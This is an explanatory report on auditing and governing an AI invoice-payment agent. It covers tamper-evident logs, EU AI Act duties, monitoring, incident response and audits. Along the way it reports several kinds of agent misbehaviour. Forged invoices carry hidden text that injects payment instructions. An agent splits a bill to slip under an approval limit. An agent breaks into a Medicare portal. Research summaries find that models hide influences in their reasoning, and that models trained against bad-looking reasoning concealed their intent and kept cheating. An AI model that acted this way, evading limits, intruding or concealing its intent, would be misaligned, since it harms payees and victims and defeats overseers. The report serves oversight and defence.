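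ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier version of the international draft, requires an organisation to identify its own requirements for protecting the integrity and confidentiality of logs. It lists checks for tampering as something logging "can include". A company could therefore decide, with reasons, that restricted access and a second copy are enough.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on log protection. If a system could do irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months.

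Neither draft is law, and the European one does not yet carry a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the end of 2026 for the delayed AI Act standards, but the catalogue entry for the logging draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

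### What a useful record contains

A record should let someone who wasn't there work out what happened. The table shows one for the missing payment.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December, 10:14:07 UTC | The order of events |
| Agent | invoice-agent-01 | Which agent acted |
| User | Head of accounts payable, by a delegation valid until 30 June | Whose authority the agent used |
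| Model | The provider's dated version name | Whether the model had changed |
| Policy | Instructions version 14, payment rules version 6 | Which rules applied |
| Input | Email 88213 and its hash | What the agent had read |
| Tool call | Pay 1,840 euros to the account ending 9902 for order 7731 | What the agent requested |
| Tool's answer | Accepted, reference P-55102, release at 16:00 | What the payment system did |
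| Approval | None required: under 5,000 euros, account last changed on 14 August | Why no employee checked the payment |
| Parent task | Invoice task 40117 | Which other records belong with this one |

From this log, the company can see that the agent paid the account on the supplier's record, and that no employee checked it because the last change was more than three months old. The company next needs to find out who changed the account in August. If the log had contained only "payment successful", the company would have had to start by guessing.

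The payment system should record the approval rule it applied, even when no approval was required. An empty approval field could mean that the rules required no approval, that an employee skipped it, or that the software failed to record it.

The payment system holds the agent's payments until four o'clock, so an "accepted" response from the tool does not mean that the money has left the company. The log needs another record when the system releases the payments. It also needs records of refused requests.

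### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash chain links each record to the one before it, so that nobody can change an old record without affecting everything after it. SHA-256 is a common way of calculating a hash. If h(i) is the hash stored with record i, then:

h(i) = SHA-256(h(i−1) and record i)

Here "and" means joining the two pieces of text end to end. The calculation starts from an agreed value, h(0). The software joins h(0) to record 1 and hashes the result to get h(1), then does the same with h(1) and record 2 to get h(2), and so on. A SHA-256 hash usually appears as 64 characters, but the hashes below are invented and shortened to four.

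| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up order 7731 | 0000 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | The agent requests 1,840 euros for the account ending 9902 | 3fa9 | c41e |
| 3 | The payment system releases the payment | c41e | 82b7 |

Suppose an employee put the false account on the supplier's record in August. When the supplier complains, the employee tries to hide this by changing 9902 in the log to 4471, the last four digits of the supplier's real account number. Anyone can check the chain by recalculating the hashes from the start, but the result depends on how much the employee changed.

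| What the employee changes | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Record 2 only | Record 2 now gives 5d70, but the stored hash is c41e |
| Record 2 and its hash | Record 3 now gives e913, but the stored hash is 82b7 |
| Record 2 and both later hashes | No error |

The last row shows the main weakness of a hash chain. The method for calculating the hashes is public, so someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash, and the false log will pass the check.

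The company can prevent this by storing hashes somewhere the employee can't reach. For example, the logging software could send the latest hash to the company's external auditor every evening. The auditor would hold 82b7 from 3 December, while the rewritten log would end that day with e913. The altered record dates from the first day on which the two hashes differ. The auditor learns nothing about any payment, because a hash like this doesn't reveal the text behind it.

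Lodging hashes of the log has two limits. If an employee alters a record before that evening's hash is sent, the change goes undetected, so a company worried about quick changes should lodge hashes every few minutes. A mismatch also shows only that something changed. To recover the original account number, the company needs a second copy of the log.

Digital signatures can also help reveal tampering. If separate software signs each record with a secret key, an administrator who controls the storage cannot produce valid signatures for a rewritten log unless they can also use the key.

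### A proposed format for agents

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual submission with no intended status as a standard. The August version expires in February 2027. A vendor that advertises its agent logs as "IETF-compliant" because they follow this draft is misleading its customers.

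The draft is still a useful example because it deals with several problems that general logging formats ignore. One is timing, since a record written after a payment can't prove that anyone checked the payment beforehand. For high-risk systems, Sharif therefore wants two records for every action that moves money, one of the decision to allow it and one of the result. Each record has a field stating whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action.

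However, that field only records what the software reports. A stronger safeguard would be to have the payment system refuse any request from the invoice agent without a receipt from the log, so that the money could not move until the first record existed.

The draft has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and the previous hash. The model version and the policy reference are optional, and the format has no dedicated field for the person on whose authority the agent acts. A company that adopts the format should make the model version and policy reference mandatory and add a field for that person.

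Each of Sharif's chains also covers only one session, meaning one bounded run of the agent. If the invoice agent starts a new session for every invoice, someone could delete all the records of one payment without breaking any other chain. The draft recommends storing a closing hash for each session in a separate append-only system. This is essential for the invoice agent, since deleting a whole session would otherwise be the easiest way to hide a payment.

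Rebuilding a chain takes little computing time. Sharif estimates about 0.1 milliseconds to put a record into standard form and 0.01 milliseconds to hash it. If the invoice agent produces eight records per payment, or 320,000 a year, an employee with full access could rebuild a year's chain in about 35 seconds.

The draft is unreliable as a guide to the law. It places the six-month minimum in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26, and its compliance checklist presents the fields for remote biometric identification as if they applied to every high-risk system. Companies should check their duties against the Act itself.

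### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its records since the software wrote them. It is complete if every relevant event has a record. It is true if the records match what happened. Hash chains help only with integrity. The terms can cause confusion in contracts because the European draft standard defines integrity to include accuracy and completeness. A customer who asks for "log integrity" should specify which of these properties the vendor is promising.

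The completeness of the log depends first on which component writes it. The model should have no part in writing it, and the scaffolding is not ideal either, because a fault there could affect both a payment and its record. Sharif recommends a separate component, such as a gateway that every tool call must pass through, and argues that it has no incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true of the software, but the people who run the gateway may report to the same manager as the agent's owner. A gateway also misses any call that bypasses it.

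The company therefore needs to compare the agent's log with records that other organisations keep. Suppose that in December the log contains 3,331 payments, the payment system's own records contain 3,333 and the bank statement contains 3,332. Matching the payments by reference number turns up three differences:

| Where the payment appears | Where it is missing | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment system, bank | Agent's log | The scaffolding crashed before writing the record |
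| Payment system, bank | Agent's log | Another program used the agent's credentials |
| Agent's log, payment system | Bank | The bank rejected the payment because the account was closed |

The second difference is the most serious. Checking the hash chain could not have found it, because the agent's log was intact but never contained the payment. The company should compare individual payments, not just totals, since one missing payment and one extra payment would leave the totals equal.

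The same comparison would expose the employee who changed 9902 to 4471, because the bank statement would still show 9902. This works without hashes, as long as someone other than the employee makes the comparison.

Truth is harder to establish. In the case of the missing 1,840 euros, the agent's log, the payment system and the bank all correctly record a payment to the account ending 9902, but none of them records that the account belonged to a fraudster. Before the red team's finding, the agent could also enter "bank details confirmed: yes" even when nobody had phoned the supplier, and a hash chain would have preserved that false entry.

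The company can check facts outside its own systems only by asking someone who knows them. For example, it could send suppliers a monthly list of payments and ask them to report any that didn't arrive, which a supplier missing 1,840 euros would have good reason to do.

### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, for example "the account matches the supplier's record, so I will pay". This text is an unreliable explanation for a payment because it is also output from the model and may leave out what actually influenced the decision.

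Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. If a line of text in an invoice influenced an agent's payment in the same way, the agent's reasoning might well not mention it.

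A model can also give a plausible account of a method it didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the one.

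These experiments used older models, and newer models' stated reasons may be more faithful. But developers still don't rely on the text alone. Anthropic, for example, also examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity when it tested the model.

Written reasoning is still useful for finding problems. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that an automated monitor caught considerably more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. They also found that a model trained to avoid reasoning that looked bad could learn to hide its intention and keep cheating. The company should therefore investigate at once if the invoice agent's reasoning includes "the invoice tells me to skip the check", but a lack of suspicious reasoning is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved properly.

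The company can get better evidence by running the agent several times with one thing changed, as the red team did when it removed the hidden text from its forged invoices. To do this for a real payment, the company needs the exact email, the passages from the retrieval index, the contents of the agent's memory and the same model version. Keeping the inputs is therefore more useful than keeping the model's explanation. Some model providers return only a summary of the reasoning anyway.

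### Following a task across agents and firms

Reconstructing what happened becomes harder when several agents work on one invoice. Suppose the invoice agent passes a disputed bill to a second agent, which asks a haulage firm's agent whether the goods arrived. The invoice agent pays after the answer comes back, and the record of what happened is split across the logs of three agents at two firms.

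All the records need a shared identifier so that the company can find them later. Trace Context, a web standard, already lets one service pass such an identifier to the next. Each record should also name the step that led to it, because timestamps alone don't reliably show the order. If the haulage firm's clock runs three minutes slow, its answer will appear to come before the question. In Sharif's format, an agent that splits its work starts a separate session for each part, and the record of the delegation points to the new session.

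Inside the company, one team can enforce these rules, but the haulage firm may drop the identifier, delete its logs after 30 days or refuse to share them. The contract should therefore require the firm to keep the identifier, store the records for an agreed period and produce them within a set number of days. The firm may reasonably want conditions on access in return. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the draft ISO/IEC standard allows third parties access to logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

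The two firms can also protect each other's records with little extra work by logging the hash of every message they send or receive. If the haulage firm's agent wrote "delivered on 1 December" and someone later changes this in the firm's log to "not delivered", the altered message will no longer match the hash in the company's log. The firms can check this without showing each other their whole logs.

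### Personal data in the log

An audit trail can easily become a collection of personal data that the company overlooks. For example, an invoice from a self-employed electrician contains a name, an address and a bank account number. Because each request to the model repeats the earlier text, a log that stores every request in full may contain those details four or five times for a single invoice.

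EU data-protection law requires companies to limit the personal data they use to what they need for their purpose. The log can contain the email's hash and a reference to the email, while the email itself stays in a store that only a few people can open. Sharif's draft follows this approach and bars raw inputs and outputs from the audit records. An investigator then needs both the log and the store. The hash can confirm that a copy of the invoice is unaltered, but it cannot be used to recover a lost one.

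Hashing does not make data anonymous. The draft states that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data, which is misleading for short or predictable data. If someone has the hash of a payment request and knows everything in the request except the amount, they can find the amount by guessing. There are only 500,000 possible amounts in cents up to 5,000 euros, and at 0.01 milliseconds each, an ordinary computer could try them all in five seconds. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company stores that value separately.

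The log also shows which employee approved each payment and how long they took. A manager could use it to rank staff by speed, which would encourage careless approvals. Sharif suggests identifying people by role or pseudonym. The company must still be able to find out who approved a fraudulent payment, so someone outside the accounts department could keep the list that links pseudonyms to names.

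Deleting a record breaks the hash chain because later records depend on it. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted record with a "tombstone" that contains the reason for the deletion and the original hash, so the rest of the chain still passes the check. But an employee who can create tombstones can also remove an embarrassing record and give privacy as the reason, so each deletion should require a second person's approval. A simpler design keeps personal data out of the chain, so the company can delete an email without changing the log.

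### Storage costs and retention

Storage costs little for an agent like this. Sharif puts a record with optional fields at up to 2,000 bytes, so a year's 320,000 records take up at most about 640 megabytes. If each payment also involves four 40-kilobyte requests to the model and a 500-kilobyte invoice file, storing these full inputs adds about 26 gigabytes a year, which costs around a euro a month at ordinary cloud prices. Signing takes about two milliseconds per record, which is hardly noticeable when the model needs several seconds to answer. An outside timestamp can take up to 200 milliseconds, so it makes sense to request one for a batch of records.

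These figures would be very different for an agent that processes video or makes thousands of tool calls a second. The draft ISO/IEC standard warns that logging can slow a system down and that its benefits have to justify its cost. For the invoice agent, the larger expense is the time people spend comparing the records and investigating differences.

Because storage is so cheap, companies may be inclined to keep everything forever, but data-protection law doesn't allow this for personal data without a good reason. Datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for retention schedules. The invoice agent has no such baseline, so the company has to choose and justify its own periods. They might look like this:

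| What the company keeps | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and payment records | As long as tax and accounting law requires, usually several years | Legal duty |
| Log records without personal details | The same period | They explain the payments |
| Full model inputs, memory contents and reasoning | 12 months | Investigating errors and fraud |
| Lodged hashes | As long as the oldest log record | Checking the log |

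The 12-month limit is based on how long the harm can stay hidden. An unpaid supplier will usually complain within weeks, but a false note in the agent's memory can go unused for months before it affects a payment. In the example, the account changed in August, almost five months before the supplier phoned. With a three-month limit, the company would have lost the agent's inputs from the time of the change. The deletion software also needs a pause function so that it doesn't delete evidence during an investigation.

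Finally, the company should be able to prove that it retains the records it has promised to keep. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* lists proof of log retention among the common gaps at deployers. The company can test its retention by picking a payment from eleven months ago and asking someone outside the agent's team to reconstruct it from the records. This may reveal a missing email or a file nobody can open before a supplier asks about a payment.

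## Handling changes and incidents after launch

The finance director approved the tests, permissions and assurance case for one version of the invoice agent. That version will soon change as the builder rewrites its instructions and suppliers replace components, and eventually a payment will go wrong. The company should decide in advance which changes require the approval to be reconsidered and how staff will respond to an incident.

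### Which changes reopen an approval

The review a change needs after launch should depend on what the change can affect. When a change lets the agent do something new, or do more damage, the person who accepted the risk has to decide again. When the agent keeps the same powers but may use them differently, a new test is enough as long as the agent passes. Other changes only need an entry in the log. The company has to repeat the approval sometimes, or it ends up with an agent that nobody approved. But if it repeats the whole approval after every edit, its staff will soon stop making edits or stop reporting them.

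| Change to the invoice agent | Decision | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The usual team adds 50 signed contracts to the retrieval index | Log only | The new hash |
| The company lowers the payment limit to 3,000 euros | Log only | Whether employees can handle the extra approvals |
| The builder rewrites part of the instructions | Retest | Forged invoices, and 200 genuine old ones |
| The provider replaces the hosted model | Retest | The same, plus newly written attacks |
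| The agent starts reading messages from a supplier portal | Re-approve | Who can write there, and what hidden text could do |
| The builder switches on long-term memory | Re-approve | False notes planted weeks before the agent uses them |
| The agent gets a tool for adding payees | Re-approve | Whether it needs the tool at all |
| The payment limit rises to 10,000 euros | Re-approve | Expected losses against the yearly tolerance |
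| The agent starts ranking job applicants | Re-approve | Its class under the EU AI Act, before anything else |

Replacing the agent's model is the hardest change to classify, because it can affect every decision the agent makes but leaves the limits in the payment system in place. It is therefore reasonable to retest the agent and, if it fails, to refer the matter back to the finance director.

Small changes can also add up. If the builder may release any edit that raises the share of forged invoices the agent pays by at most two percentage points over the previous version, seven edits could raise it from 20% to 34%, above the 33% at which the assurance case fails. The company should instead compare each version with a fixed pass mark. That mark needs to be somewhat below 33%, because even with 500 forged invoices in each test, two equally good versions can easily differ by five points by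 chance.

Some changes take effect before the company can test them. If the model provider retires the old version on Friday, the company can't keep using it until the retest is finished. It should decide in advance how the agent will operate in the meantime, for example with employees approving every payment until the new version passes. The same rule works for urgent security updates, which the company should install at once and test afterwards.

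### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system such as the screening agent after launch is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. Providers of recruitment systems carry out this assessment themselves, so they also decide whether a change was substantial, unless an authority questions that decision.

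This definition suits products that change in releases. If the vendor of the screening agent replaces its scoring model in version 3, someone has decided on the change, it has a date, and the vendor can compare the new version with the old one. But an agent can gain a tool without a release, a decision by the vendor, or a comparison of versions. Suppose a server that the screening agent already uses adds a tool for searching applicants' social media profiles, and the agent starts calling it the same afternoon. The agent is now using data that nobody assessed, although neither the vendor nor the employer has changed anything.

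Memory makes the definition even harder to apply. The screening agent might store a note each time a recruiter rejects one of its suggestions. After three months, the notes could lead the agent to favor graduates of two universities, although its model, code and instructions have not changed since launch. No single note looks like a substantial modification, and it is hard to say how many together would count as one.

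The Act deals with part of this problem. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers of such systems to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions.

I doubt an authority would accept that a provider has foreseen every change, and so never makes a substantial one, just because it wrote that its agent "may use additional tools and information". Nobody can assess whether unnamed tools comply. The provider would do better to list the permitted tools and what the memory may contain, and have the scaffolding refuse anything else. Adding a tool then requires a new release, which makes the Act's definition workable again.

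### Monitoring the agent in use

Monitoring is meant to catch unplanned changes, including new fraud tactics. Most of the useful measures come from records the company already keeps.

| Measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refused attempts by the agent to confirm bank details | 1 | Examine the invoice the same day |
| Payments in the bank's records but not in the agent's log | 1 | Stop the agent until someone explains them |
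| Complaints from suppliers about missing payments | 1 | Trace the payment |
| Forged invoices caught in a quarter | More than 8 | Suspend payments to new accounts |
| Invoices the agent rejects in a week | Fewer than 14 or more than 34 | Read a sample and repeat the tests |

A threshold of one makes sense for events that are rare and serious. The last threshold depends on how many invoices the agent normally rejects. The agent handles about 800 invoices a week, and suppose it normally rejects 3% of them, or 24. Chance alone will keep the number between 14 and 34 in about 97% of weeks, so an alarm set to that range will go off falsely once or twice a year. If the agent began rejecting 5%, the weekly number would average 40 and set off the alarm in about four weeks out of five. A narrower range would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms.

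The company also has to decide who may stop the agent. At NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to build a decision tree in advance, covering what they can isolate without breaking production and what doing nothing would cost. For the invoice agent, a day's stop might cost 300 euros in extra work, while doing nothing could cost up to 200,000 euros, the daily cap. Stopping is therefore worthwhile even if the chance of such a loss is only one in 600. Anyone in accounts payable should be able to stop the agent without asking, but restarting it should require its owner and someone from outside the team.

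Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, which matters for agents that pass work to each other. Much of the data will have to come from deployers. For example, the vendor of the screening agent cannot see whom an employer eventually hired. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of the system and tell the provider and the authority if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed.

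### What counts as an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The definitions in them are also useful to a company that only deploys agents.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed to define its task or ensure human oversight. Examples include unauthorised payments. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, and a footnote excludes anything an agent does because of a prompt injection. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

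| What happens | Under the agencies' definitions |
|---|---|
| The agent splits an invoice for 9,000 euros to avoid the limit, and both payments go out | Control incident |
| It tries the same thing and the payment system refuses | Near-miss |
| Hidden text in a forged invoice leads it to pay a fraudster | Neither, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| It misreads a number and pays an invoice twice | Probably neither, unless the mistake breaks a control |

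The invoice agent's most expensive risk, the forged invoice, therefore falls outside the definition. The agencies exclude it because the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, while an attack on a system or its information is a cybersecurity incident, which existing guidance already covers. But when a payment first goes missing, the company does not yet know whether an attacker was involved. It needs a single procedure for all four events and can determine the cause later.

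The agencies have also described the practices inconsistently. An NSA press release (2026) says control incidents involve "real-world impacts", although under the joint document an incident need not affect anyone outside. The press release also urges all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, a much wider audience than the joint document addresses. A contract that refers to "control incidents" should quote the intended definition.

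NIST's report on the May workshop, IR 8621, is broader than the ten practices, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's areas for future work include collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. Its slides for the workshop propose one line of work on attacks and another on misuse and malfunction. The second concentrates on national security and public safety, so deployers of ordinary office agents may have to wait for guidance on errors such as paying an invoice twice.

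In *Thought for the week*, Baker McKenzie lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) writes that few organisations have updated their incident plans for AI. He recommends the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework with a section on how providers and their customers should divide responsibilities.

### Working through an incident

Suppose an employee notices that the invoice agent has split a 9,000-euro bill between two purchase orders with the same supplier. The payment system adds up payments only within each order, so it let both halves through. The supplier was owed the money, but nobody approved the payment.

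The employee cuts off the agent's access to the payment system. The company should then save the evidence before anyone tries to repair the agent. If the builder corrects the instructions first, the company may never find out why the agent split the bill. It needs copies of the agent's inputs, memory and settings, and it should immediately ask the model provider and tool suppliers to keep their own logs. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for serious incidents with high-risk systems. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

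The company then has to find out how often this has happened. It searches for suppliers that received more than 5,000 euros in several payments within a week, reads those invoices, and finds 11 more split bills, all dated after an instruction to clear the backlog by the end of the month. This pattern makes the incident more severe than a single odd payment would be. The joint document tells organisations to set criteria and severity scores in advance, but it lists the scores themselves as an area for future work. The company could use its own simple scale, based on the money at stake, whether anyone outside was harmed, and whether a control failed.

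Next, and on the same day, the company needs to tell the finance director and the agent's builder, whose other customers may have the same fault. If money had gone to the wrong account, the company would call the bank first, because the bank has a better chance of recovering it within hours than within days. If the agent had emailed an electrician's bank details to another supplier, EU data-protection law would normally give the company 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

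To fix the fault, the payment system should add up payments by supplier as well as by order. After a retest, the agent can restart with a lower limit for a few weeks. The agencies also advise organisations to run drills and to work with independent external auditors and evaluators. Here, an outside auditor is most useful for checking the search for split payments, because the builder may look only for the kind of split it already knows about.

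Near-misses deserve the same kind of review, though a shorter one. If the payment system had refused the second half of the bill, the company would have lost nothing and still learned that the agent tries to get around the limit.

### Serious incidents under Article 73

Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

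- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer became aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete, so an unfinished investigation does not justify a delay.

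If the screening agent rejected every applicant over 55, that would probably breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. But each applicant sees only their own rejection, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of them. The 15-day reporting period starts when someone becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never makes the comparison may never have to report. Reporting under Article 73 therefore depends on the monitoring required by Article 72. For Annex III systems, both articles will matter in practice from December 2027.

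The invoice agent isn't high-risk, so the company could lose 200,000 euros in a day without having to report anything under Article 73.

Incident reports will be easier to compare if they contain the same information. The standard ISO/IEC 25870 covers the data elements for reporting AI incidents. According to NIST's slides, work on it has included a review of the EU and Californian AI laws and of older reporting schemes for software vulnerabilities, medical devices and consumer products.

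### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach.

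| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
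| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

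More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it already had the evidence but had apparently not looked at it. The agent's first, failed attempt at the other agency was at least a near-miss under the October definitions. An alert on that attempt might have led someone to stop the agent before it reached Medicare.

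At least another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. A notification deadline would have helped most here. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours, the period New York's RAISE Act sets for reports to the state, the email would have arrived by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier. I know of no AI law that clearly imposed such a duty. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, California's SB 53 covers much graver incidents, and both require reports to authorities rather than victims. The ten practices now advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and notify government, but they are voluntary and appeared four months after the breach.

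The last nine days of the delay occurred in Australia. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, where it sat unread for about 36 hours. The agency's security team then spent several days confirming the flaw before the news reached the top of government. OpenAI could have also phoned the national cyber authorities. Services Australia could have required staff to send any report of a completed intrusion to its security chief immediately, even if nobody had confirmed it.

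### What the guidance does for victims

The October practices have drawn criticism for neglecting organisations like Services Australia. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism has some support in the practices, which are mostly instructions for whoever runs the agent and give an outside organisation no right to a warning, to the agent's logs or to compensation. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), have a similar gap. They define reporting as a formal notice to a government body, and information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so an organisation whose server an agent has broken into does not clearly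 fit either definition.

The best defense of the guidance is that it rightly addresses whoever can stop the agent and holds its records. One of its ten practices also covers coordination with affected parties, and another part calls for a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Victims already have plenty of guidance, because they can fix a server vulnerability the same way whether a person or an agent found it.

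This reply is convincing about repairing the server but not about finding out what happened. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before the email arrived, and it then depended on OpenAI to tell it what the agent had read. Voluntary guidance cannot solve this problem, because the organisation that has to give the warning would be embarrassed by it. A law could require that organisation to notify victims within a fixed time and to preserve the logs for them. The Australian government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

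Until then, an outside organisation can at least make itself easy to warn by having a security contact that someone monitors at night. Suppliers are the outsiders most likely to lose money through the invoice agent, so the company using it could promise in its supplier contracts to tell them within three days if the agent has sent their money or data to the wrong place.

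## Commissioning and reading an independent audit

The company has so far produced most of the evidence about its invoice agent, and its suppliers, customers and insurer have to trust what it tells them. An independent audit gives them the opinion of someone with less reason to want the agent approved. The company also relies on other people's audits, because it cannot inspect the firm that sells it a payment tool or the developer that trained its model. Decisions made before the auditor starts work largely determine what an audit can show.

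### Deciding what to ask for

The company should begin with the specific claim it wants checked, such as "In 2026, an employee phoned the supplier before every payment to a new or recently changed account." A claim like "The invoice agent is safe" is too vague, because nobody could say what evidence would refute it.

The auditor then needs criteria for judging the evidence. For this claim, the company's own payment rules are enough. Broader claims, such as good governance, need a published standard, which two auditors may still apply differently. NTIA's *independent evaluations*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, mentions a commenter who wanted AI audits to stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be liable for false assurance. This makes sense for the auditor, but the questions that are easy to answer may not be the important ones. An auditor can say whether employees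 made the phone calls, but the company also wants to know whether the calls expose forgeries, which requires a test with planted invoices.

The audit should cover the whole payment process, from the mailbox to the bank, including the people who approve payments. An audit of the scaffolding alone would miss a payment rule that someone had switched off.

The claim and the scope of the audit determine what the auditor needs access to. Here the auditor needs the bank's records, the phone records, the payment system's settings and time alone with the employees who make the calls. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a toolkit with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage and interview questions for each of those people. Interviews can reveal what the records don't, such as an employee ticking "supplier phoned" before dialling.

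The auditor should not have designed or advised on the controls under review. One person may not know enough to conduct the whole audit. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of the audit firm Schellman argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to assess controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

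The period an audit covers matters because an audit of the settings on 1 December shows only that they were right on that day. In an audit of the whole year, the auditor can also check whether the rule held in August, when the usual approver was on holiday.

Before anyone knows the result, the company should decide who will see the report. Otherwise it will be tempted to share only good reports. The board and the finance director need the full version. Suppliers and the insurer may get a summary, but the auditor should write it so that the company cannot leave out the failures.

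### Internal audit and ISO/IEC 42001

Several kinds of assessment are already available, and they answer quite different questions.

| Assessment | What the assessor examines | Who does it | What it could show about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Whatever the board asks for | Employees outside the agent's team | Almost anything, if outsiders trust the company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | A certification body | That the company has routines for finding and handling risks |
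| SOC 2 report | Controls over an information system | Licensed accountants | Whether certain controls worked over a period |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An agent's controls and behaviour | An accredited audit firm | How the agent responded to a set of tests |
| EU conformity assessment | Compliance with the rules for high-risk systems | Often the provider itself | Nothing, because the agent isn't high-risk |

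Internal audit is the natural place to start because the company's own auditors can see everything, cost little extra and may find missing records before an outside firm charges to find them. They should report to the board rather than the finance director, who approved the agent and would otherwise be judging criticism of that decision. Outsiders will still give the auditors' opinion less weight because it comes from company employees.

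ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, dates from December 2023. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation that wants a certificate must explain any it leaves out. The certifier first reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

Because the certifier doesn't have to test the agent, it might only confirm that the company has a red-teaming procedure and has followed it. As with the NIST framework, an agent that pays one forged invoice in five would not by itself rule out certification if the company had assessed and accepted that risk. The certificate also covers only the activities named in its scope statement, which might include a vendor's chatbot but not its invoice agent.

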